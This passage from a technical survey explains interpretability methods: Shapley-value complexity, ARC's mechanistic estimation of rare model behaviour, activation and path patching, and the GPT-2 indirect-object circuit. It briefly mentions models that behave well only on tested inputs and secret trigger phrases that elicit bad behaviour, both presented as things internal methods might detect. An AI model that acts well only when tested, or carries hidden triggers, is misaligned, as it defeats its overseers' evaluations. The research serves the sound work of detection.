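Neural networks have no such list of leaves, and their Shapley values can be hard to compute even when every weight is known. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves this for networks with sigmoid units by turning a voting game into a network. Each player in the game holds some number of votes, and a motion passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. A player is a "dummy" if its votes never change the result. A sigmoid unit with the votes as its weights and the quota as its threshold imitates the vote, and a player is a dummy exactly when its Shapley value is below a tiny bound. A fast way to compute Shapley values would therefore also be a fast way to find dummies, and nobody knows a fast way to find them in all games.

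The difficulty depends on the architecture. Marzouk and colleagues proved that exact computation takes polynomial time for linear recurrent networks and for tensor trains, which are models built as a chain of small arrays of numbers. With enough processors in parallel, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. They also found that for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, the computation takes polynomial time if the width (the number of neurons in a layer) is fixed, but remains hard if only the depth is fixed.

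To see why width matters, suppose an algorithm goes through the $M$ inputs one at a time and keeps a running count for each neuron in the first layer. With $w$ neurons there are at most about $M^w$ combinations of counts, and the final combination determines everything that later layers do. For three neurons and 100 inputs this is a million combinations. For the thousands of neurons in a layer of a language model, there are far too many combinations to track.

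Results like these concern the worst case, and an actual network may be easier to analyze. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a feature's contribution across many subsets of features at once. If the bounds for a group of subsets are too far apart, the algorithm splits the group by whether the subsets contain a chosen feature, then calculates new bounds for each part. When the network behaves linearly across a group, the two bounds are equal and the algorithm doesn't need to split that group further.

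The algorithm was tested on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with the picture divided into 64 patches. Querying the network on all $2^{64}$ subsets of patches would take about 580,000 years at a million queries a second. The algorithm found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the output was constant across very many subsets.

The results on ordinary data tables were more modest. Plain enumeration was faster up to about a million subsets, but beyond that it ran out of memory. The new algorithm gave exact values for up to $2^{25}$ subsets. It also gave fairly tight bounds for one table with $2^{60}$ subsets, but not for three other tables with fewer than 60 features.

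A single run of KernelSHAP is much faster than this and accurate enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show how large its error is. Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 100 times to estimate the error, and on two of three tables those runs took longer than computing the exact values.

### Replacing samples with deduction

The usual way to estimate a model's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. This method is hard to beat because it works equally well on every model.

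Sampling works badly for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion inputs, a million runs will almost certainly miss it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wants to estimate such probabilities from the model's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the internals show that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is $10^{-18}$. Measuring each condition separately would take about three million samples in total, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about $10^{18}$.

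Getting the structure wrong can make the estimate far too low. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from the model's structure. ARC has no formal definition, but one of its researchers gives a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a rough argument from the weights suggests that a model's average output is 0, and someone then tries 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because the structure gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

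That seems perverse if the model really does output 1 everywhere. ARC answers that some short explanation for this must then exist, and that the estimator should have been given it. The rule makes more sense for a model that might behave well only on the inputs people test.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$, where $c$ sets the question and $x$ is the random input to average over. The principle states that each architecture has a mechanistic estimator $G$, and that for any weights there is an explanation $\pi$, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, with which

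$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, and $G$ is allowed only about as much time as those runs would take. The question $c$ prevents cheating, because without it the explanation could just be the answer, written down in advance.

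A short explanation could exist without anyone being able to find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the model trains and takes about as long as the training. If this is true, safety estimates of this kind would roughly double the computation needed to train a model.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC has made the most progress on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of the layers described in section one, without attention heads. The method works on distributions instead of individual inputs. For example, if a neuron computes $z = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, where both inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, then $z$ is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. A formula then gives the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ as $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99.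 Estimating this average to within 1% by sampling typically takes about 21,000 runs.

In the next layer this is no longer exact. The ReLU outputs aren't Gaussian, because they are never negative, and they are correlated, because they share inputs. When a neuron adds up hundreds of them, the sum is nearly Gaussian, and the method tracks its deviation using cumulants. These are a series of statistics that begins with the mean (first order) and the variances and covariances (second order). Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure the deviation.

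The algorithm first fixes a highest order $K$. It then works through the network:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. The means are 0, the variances are 1, and everything else is 0.
2. At each weight matrix, it computes the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the layer before. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each activation function, it replaces the function with a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables. A formula then gives the cumulants of the outputs, and the algorithm drops the terms beyond what it can afford to track. The error enters here.
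4. At the last layer, it returns the first cumulant, which is the estimated mean output.

The method runs no inputs through the network. Each increase in $K$ multiplies the work by roughly the width $n$ and divides the squared error by roughly $n$, which is only as efficient as sampling. The advantage over sampling comes from storing the cumulants of third order and above compactly, which saves a further factor of $n$.

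To estimate the expected output of a network of width $n$ with a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, because it needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs and each run involves about $n^2$ multiplications per layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved that their best algorithm takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof requires random weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and an $\varepsilon^2$ no larger than order $1/n^2$.

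They then tested the algorithms on ReLU networks of width 256. With four hidden layers, the best ones in some cases matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling at $K = 4$.

Counting operations also makes the method look faster than it is. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this. Until then, sampling may be the better choice for someone who just wants an answer soon.

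### Rare events

The method's advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether the neuron's value exceeds 3, so the average output became the probability of an unusual event. They gave the method about as many operations as 5,695 sampled runs would use. For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, its relative error was under 30%, and it still beat the alternatives until the events were almost 10,000 times rarer.

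A sampler with the same budget will miss an event with a probability of one in 570,000 about 99% of the time, and so estimate its probability as zero. In the other 1% of cases, the estimate will be at least one in 5,695, which is 100 times too high. Wu and colleagues found that always guessing zero does better than sampling.

An estimator that worked on the weights might detect that some secret phrase, like those in the previous section, leads to bad behaviour without finding the phrase itself. So far ARC has shown this only for unusual values in random networks, which have nothing hidden in them.

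### What contestants found on deeper networks

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to do better. Entrants received the weights of random MLPs and had to estimate the neurons' average activations within a fixed budget of operations, using any method. The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling.

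A participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, attributes this to depth. The gain from ARC's third-order algorithm fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. One entrant traced the problem to the estimated means. Each layer introduces a small error that later layers neither shrink nor enlarge, so the errors accumulate over the 32 layers.

The samplers also benefited from using the weights, so these results don't show that black-box methods are better. One team first used a quick Gaussian calculation to find the neurons that were almost always off or almost always on. It skipped or simplified these and concentrated its samples on the uncertain ones. According to the survey, this entry had the lowest raw error of any published method, though the leaders of the contest had published nothing.

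For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower (width 1,024, 16 layers) to give cumulant methods a better chance, and it worked. *Everything we tried*, a write-up by 504aldo, a one-person team that ranked about tenth in September, reports that a third-order cumulant method beat sampling by a factor of about 200 at that size. The method uses some constants fitted to eight of the contest's networks. The leading entries did better still.

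Which approach works better thus depends on width and depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most as $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, and the ratio $L/n$ was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second. The language model Gaperon has a ratio of 1/128, but this alone doesn't show that it would be an easy case, because Gaperon is a transformer with trained weights.

### Trained networks, from 10 parameters to 432

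The algorithm depends on random weights because it assumes that low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would drop them. To study trained models, ARC began with *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks (8 to 1,408 parameters) trained on simple tasks.

One of them has 10 parameters and takes in two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$. It should give the position of the second-largest number, which here is the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons, which start at zero. At each step, it multiplies their old values by one matrix, adds the new number times a pair of weights, and applies ReLU. A final matrix turns the two neurons' values into a score for each position.

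ARC also built a perfect version by hand that shows how this can work. After the first number, one neuron holds $x_0$ if $x_0$ is positive, and the other holds $-x_0$ if $x_0$ is negative. After the second number, the neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. At most one of these can be positive, and which one it is shows which number is larger.

The trained network does nearly the same. Let $\Delta$ be the second position's score minus the first's. It should be positive when $x_0$ is larger and negative when $x_1$ is larger. Because the network consists of ReLUs without constant terms, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges around the origin, and within each wedge

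$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

for two positive numbers $a_0$ and $a_1$ that one can calculate from the weights. There are six wedges. In four of them, the larger coefficient is on the side that makes $\Delta$ come out with the right sign everywhere. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048.

The network is therefore wrong only in two thin slivers, between the line $x_0 = x_1$ and the line where $\Delta$ is zero. The slopes of these lines differ by about 1/2,048, which near 45 degrees makes an angle of half that, or 1/4,096 of a radian. The two slivers together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of $2\pi$. If both inputs are independent standard Gaussians, every direction is equally likely, so the error rate is

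$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would take about 1.3 million runs to produce 100 errors and estimate the rate to within about 10%. The calculation also shows where the errors are and how to remove them.

Checking every wedge is feasible only because there are six, and the count can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For a network with 32 parameters that handles three numbers, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the computation, and the estimate was still only about as efficient as sampling.

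The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers worked out what some of its 16 hidden neurons do. One holds roughly the largest number so far, and another the largest when one particular number is left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other neurons are densely connected, and small approximation errors add up. Although the researchers understood a good deal about how the network works, they could not use that knowledge to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC has put this to other researchers as a challenge.

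### Language models

ARC has also tried to estimate the probabilities of rare events in trained transformers. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on models with one to four layers, where the event was that a particular token, such as "tree", was the most likely next one. The events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method was limited to about 100,000 runs. The best method that Hilton classes as white-box split the activations at the last hidden layer into two parts and recombined them across samples, which produced many artificial cases from few real ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this.

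Hilton classes importance sampling as black-box, but he grants that the label is somewhat arbitrary, and these versions used gradients to choose the inputs. By the definitions used here, both methods used the model's internals. In the experiment, a backward pass through the whole network was more useful than a statistical assumption about its last layer.

Nobody can yet do for a large language model what ARC did for the network with 10 parameters. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead ARC, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem is to run it and count. He thinks good explanations of such behaviour very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the work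 themselves.

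## Replacing activations to find which parts cause an output

Suppose a lender's program stores each applicant's income twice, as $u$ and $v$. The program computes the score as $3u$ and never uses $v$. Someone who can only submit applications will find that the score is always three times the income. They would find the same if the program computed $3v$ or $u + 2v$, so they can't tell which formula it uses, however many applications they submit. Recording $u$ and $v$ doesn't help either, because both predict the score perfectly.

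An engineer who can change the stored numbers needs only one experiment to find which formula the program uses. For an applicant with an income of 2, the engineer sets $u$ to 5 and leaves $v$ at 2. The score becomes 15 if the program uses $3u$, 6 if it uses $3v$ and 9 if it uses $u + 2v$. The experiment is informative because it makes $u$ and $v$ differ, which no application would do, but such experiments can mislead for the same reason.

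Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a small network with a similar property. It takes three numbers, and one of its units holds the sum of the first two, but the output depends only on another unit, which holds the sum of all three. A probe, which is a simple model trained to predict a quantity from activations, would predict the sum of the first two numbers with perfect accuracy. Changing the unit that holds this sum would not change the output.

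In programs this small, one could also find the answer by reading the weights or taking gradients. In a large network, the weights are much harder to read and gradients describe only small changes, so researchers often change the activations and see how the output changes.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

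1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute their results from the altered state.

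A common way to score each run is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The restored effect is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{restored effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the restored effect is $(3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8$. In the corrupted run, the model makes "Rome" about 2.7 times as likely as "Paris" after "The Colosseum is in". Replacing one activation makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "Rome" after the same prompt.

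The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest. The restored effects need not add up to 1. For example, if one head passes its result to another, patching either might restore 0.8. Some components have a negative effect because they lower the score of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer partly because the probability can fail to reveal these components.

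Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". Patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components respond to the landmark, and using an Italian translation instead shows which respond to the language. Neither experiment would find a component that does the same thing for both prompts, such as one that detects that the sentence is about a location.

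The direction of copying matters too, because copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. If the right answer requires correct signals from both of two heads, restoring one head in the corrupted run does nothing because the other is still wrong, but corrupting either head in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If a correct signal from either head is enough, restoring one head brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does nothing. A researcher who copies in only one direction can therefore overlook important parts. Patching one place at a time can also miss some interactions between places, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for simplified models.

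Ablation is a cruder experiment that needs no second prompt. It replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Setting an activation to zero can disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to the question. If the activation normally lies between 9 and 11, for example, those layers may depend on its being about 10. Replacing it with 10, its average, removes the variation and keeps what is constant. But both kinds of ablation remove everything the component contributes to the sentence, whereas a well-chosen patch changes only the landmark or only the language.

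### Direct and indirect effects

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) took the theory behind such experiments from the study of cause and effect in fields like medicine. Suppose a drug affects a disease but also causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches affects the disease too. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

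Vig and colleagues studied gender stereotypes in versions of GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", one version gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which here is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93.

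To find out how much of this passes through a particular neuron, let $y(w, z)$ be the ratio when the prompt contains the word $w$ and the neuron has the value it would normally have for the word $z$. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{y(\text{man}, \text{nurse})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, \text{man})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1.$$

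The direct effect comes from changing "nurse" to "man" in the prompt while holding the neuron fixed. The indirect effect comes from activation patching, which keeps "nurse" in the prompt but gives the neuron its value for "man". If this doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1.

A researcher who can change a model's activations can run the same sentence with any combination of original and replaced activations. Doctors have to compare groups of patients because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

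The stereotype effects passed through few components. Vig and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They replaced the heads' attention weights with those from the same sentence ending in "he". Replacing them in 10 heads had as large an effect as replacing them in all 144. They found no such concentration in a model with random weights, so the concentration came from training.

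An indirect effect doesn't show which route the signal takes after it leaves a component. Head A might affect the output only by supplying input to head B, or it might affect the output directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal. Ordinary patching of A can give the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by letting the change in A reach only one chosen destination. To measure A's direct effect on the output, the researcher replaces A's activation and holds every other head at its original value. To measure A's effect through B, the researcher first computes what B would receive if only A had changed, then runs the model again with only that input to B altered. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed this into a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located.

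### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Finding the components that matter doesn't explain what they compute. Geiger and colleagues proposed a way to test what they compute. Suppose a network adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$. It might add $x$ and $y$ first and then $z$, or $y$ and $z$ first and then $x$. Both methods give the same outputs, so you can't tell which one the network uses by querying it.

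A researcher guesses that the network adds $x$ and $y$ first and that a group of neurons, $L$, holds their sum. To test this, the researcher runs the network on the digits 1, 2, 3 but replaces the activations at $L$ with those from a run on 4, 5, 9. If the guess is right, the network should output $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. If $L$ holds $y + z$ instead, it should output $1 + 5 + 9 = 15$. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an exact prediction about the result.

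A single pair of inputs may not be enough. Had the second run used 4, 5, 6, both hypotheses would have predicted 12. There are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs, and the guess has to be right for all of them. In general, let $C$ be the proposed algorithm, $S$ one of its intermediate variables, and $N$ the network. The test is whether

$$C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) \quad \text{for all inputs } a \text{ and } a',$$

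where the arrow means that the quantity gets the value it would have for input $a'$, while everything else starts from $a$. If every variable in the algorithm has a matching location that passes, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network implements an algorithm.

Rotating a network's internal vectors also doesn't change the test's result, because each experiment replaces the whole vector at $L$. A useful notion of mechanism should have this property.

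Geiger and colleagues applied the test to two networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained many words like "every", "some" and "not", and a known algorithm could get the answer by comparing the two sentences phrase by phrase. BERT, a transformer, was right on 88.5% of new examples, while an older kind of network that reads the words in sequence was right on only 46.3%.

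For each step of the algorithm and each candidate location, they tried a million ordered pairs made from 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples on which the predictions never failed. For almost every step, this set included a substantial part of the 1,000 examples for BERT and a much smaller part for the other network. So BERT followed steps of the algorithm on some inputs, but this is well short of implementing the whole algorithm on every input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures such partial matches by the accuracy of the predictions.

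They also trained probes to detect one intermediate result, the logical relation between the sentences' object phrases. The probes found it at nearly every location tested, but interventions showed that the output depended on it at only a few, so at most locations the relation was present but unused, like the lender's $v$.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known discovery made with these methods comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John got to the shop, John handed a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

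Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. Path patching from each head directly to the logits showed that three heads in later layers did most to favour the right name. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on that name. To check that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, they passed the vectors for many names through the part of each head's weights that determines what it writes. The same name was among the top five tokens in the head's output more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

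Two other late heads lowered the scores of the names they attended to, including the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this reduces the penalty in training when the model is wrong.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They used path patching into the name movers' queries and found four heads in the middle layers. When they patched these heads, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The four heads therefore suppress attention to the repeated name, and they called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

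These heads could work by passing on the name "John", or by passing on the position of the first "John". In an ordinary sentence of this kind, both pieces of information pick out the same word. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. For example, if the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the repeated name is still "John", but its position is where "Mary" stands in the original. The average logit differences were:

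| Name carried by the four heads | Position of the repeated name | Position of the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing the position alone made the model favour the wrong name, so the two columns differ, whereas they would be the same if only the name mattered. The numbers fit a weighted sum, with weights of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name. This is the lender's problem in a trained model, except that the model uses both quantities and the experiment had to measure how much each one affects the output.

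Further path patching traced the position information to two kinds of heads at the second "John". Some attend directly to the first "John". Others, called induction heads, attend to the word just after it, where an earlier head has recorded the preceding word.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, using mean ablation because setting activations to zero had given noisy results. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had previously contributed little were now copying the name. Wang and colleagues suspect that this backup comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The full circuit, their name for the set of components responsible for the behaviour, has 26 heads:

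| Type of head | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Records at each word which word came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attends from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attends from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
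| Backup name mover | 8 | Copies names if the name movers are missing |

### How well the circuit passed its tests

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. This test, which they call faithfulness, is weak by itself, since a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the full model even more closely.

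They therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. When they removed random sets of heads or whole types of head, the smaller circuit failed and the 26-head circuit passed. But when they searched for the sets whose removal would do the most damage, they found some that left the logit differences of the 26-head circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the 3.56 that the circuit was meant to explain. They also checked that each head was worth including. Each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though some did so only after they had removed certain others.

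The circuit also includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, and the model could not do the task without them. So there is good evidence for what the main heads do, but the explanation is incomplete, and other circuits might pass the same tests.

The discovery also took a lot of manual work. Zhang and Nanda later tried to find the circuit by patching one head at a time. They corrupted the prompt by swapping a name and used probability as the score. They identified three of the four S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate-token heads. They concluded that finding the circuit required both path patching and extensive inspection by hand.

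### What queries could have shown

A tester with black-box access could have measured the 99.3% success rate and discovered a weakness that Wang and colleagues predicted from the circuit. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should make it rank the wrong name higher more often. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of this error from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

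From the same results, the tester could have guessed that the model detects repeated names, but could not have learned how much the later heads use the name versus its position. Even in new sentences with different names and word order, both signals would still mark the same word as the one to avoid. The tester would also have missed the backup heads, because they take over only when someone removes the name movers.

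Interventions therefore revealed details of the mechanism that queries could not, which supports the third premise. The circuit is much weaker evidence for the fourth premise, that internal methods do better than black-box work of equal effort, because it led to only one new prediction about behaviour, which a good tester might have thought of in an afternoon.

### Faster estimates

Exact patching takes one run per component for every prompt. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. But one MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, has 14,336 neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. If $M$ is the output score and a patch would change an activation from $a$ to $a'$, the estimated effect is

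$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a).$$

This estimate would be exact if the rest of the network were linear. Suppose instead that $M = a^2$ and the patch changes $a$ from 1 to 3. The true effect is $9 - 1 = 8$. The gradient at 1 is 2 and $a$ changes by 2, so the estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$, half the true effect. Adding half the second derivative times the squared change, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$, gives the correct total of 8.

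Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply this correction to language models using one more backward pass. They found that most of the error comes from how the later layers respond to the patch. A correction based only on the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was worse than no correction. For large changes, their method can also divide the path from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and correct each one.

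They compared the estimates with exact patching for the five components that mattered most on each task. The errors below are percentages of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
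| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Errors of this size can hide part of a circuit. One of the two previous-token heads in GPT-2 small ranks 7th by exact patching but only 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raises it to 12th. On factual recall, however, most of the error remained after correction, and in Pythia the one-step correction made the estimates worse. Exact patching is still better for an important claim about a few components.

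Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, combine the two methods. They patch a small sample of components exactly and check how far off the estimates were. If the typical estimate was too low by 0.02, for example, they add 0.02 to the estimates for all the components they didn't measure. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects.

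They tested this on models as large as Qwen3-32B, measuring about 1% of the neurons in each layer they studied. The average error was 14% to 18% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The total error was at most about 1% of the total effect.

Learning corrections from some prompts and using them on others was less reliable. It cut the error in average effects by at least 75% on factual recall but increased that error by 52% for one model on the indirect-object task.

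Gradient estimates can also fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them with exact patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation ($r = 0.089$). Researchers had suspected that layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component uses it, made the estimates inaccurate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2 small, but the estimates hardly improved. Researchers working with a new model should therefore check some estimates against exact patching before relying on the rest.

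### Benchmarks and longer reasoning

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing these methods on four tasks and five models. Attribution patching and related methods were among the best at finding circuits, along with methods that learn which components can be switched off. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on the benchmark improved circuit finding by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

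The benchmark's other track tests how well methods locate where a model stores a variable, such as the sum $x + y$ in the earlier example. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses interchange interventions to learn which directions in activation space play the variable's role. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. This counts against using sparse autoencoders to find a variable the researcher can already specify, but people also use them to look for concepts nobody has specified.

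Most of these tasks have a single right next word, which makes it easy to measure the effect of a patch. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to written chains of deduction. It patches heads to find which ones affect a given step, such as the choice of a premise, then uses path patching to trace how information moves between them. Each step needs a second prompt of the same format and length, with a fact or rule changed so that a different word is correct at that point. Such pairs are easy to generate for artificial logic puzzles but much harder to write for open-ended behaviour, such as giving dishonest advice, because the answer can take many forms and no single word marks the difference.

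## Adding concept directions to test what an output depends on

Some concepts, such as gender or the idea that a conversation is only a test, can show up in many words or in none, which also makes it hard to write matched prompts for activation patching. Researchers can instead run the model on many prompts of each kind and compare the average activations.

The result is a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with the concept. Let $P$ be a set of prompts that express the concept, $N$ a contrasting set, and $h(x)$ the activation vector at a chosen layer. The most common recipe takes the difference between the two means:

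$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation, $h' = h + \lambda v$, and the later layers compute from the result. Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, which average (4, 1) on texts about women and (2, 1) on texts about men. Then $v$, the difference between these averages, is (2, 0), and steering with $\lambda = 0.5$ changes an activation of (3, 5) to (4, 5). A negative $\lambda$ shifts the activation in the opposite direction.

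Averaging tends to cancel out chance differences between individual prompts, but it keeps anything that regularly accompanies the concept. If the texts about women mention nursing more often, the vector for "female" will partly represent nursing.

### The sensitivity score

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Kim and colleagues proposed measuring how fast a model's output changes as its activations move in a concept's direction. For an image classifier, this could be how fast the score for "zebra" rises as the activations move towards "stripes". If $f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, the sensitivity is

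$$S(x) = \nabla f(h) \cdot v.$$

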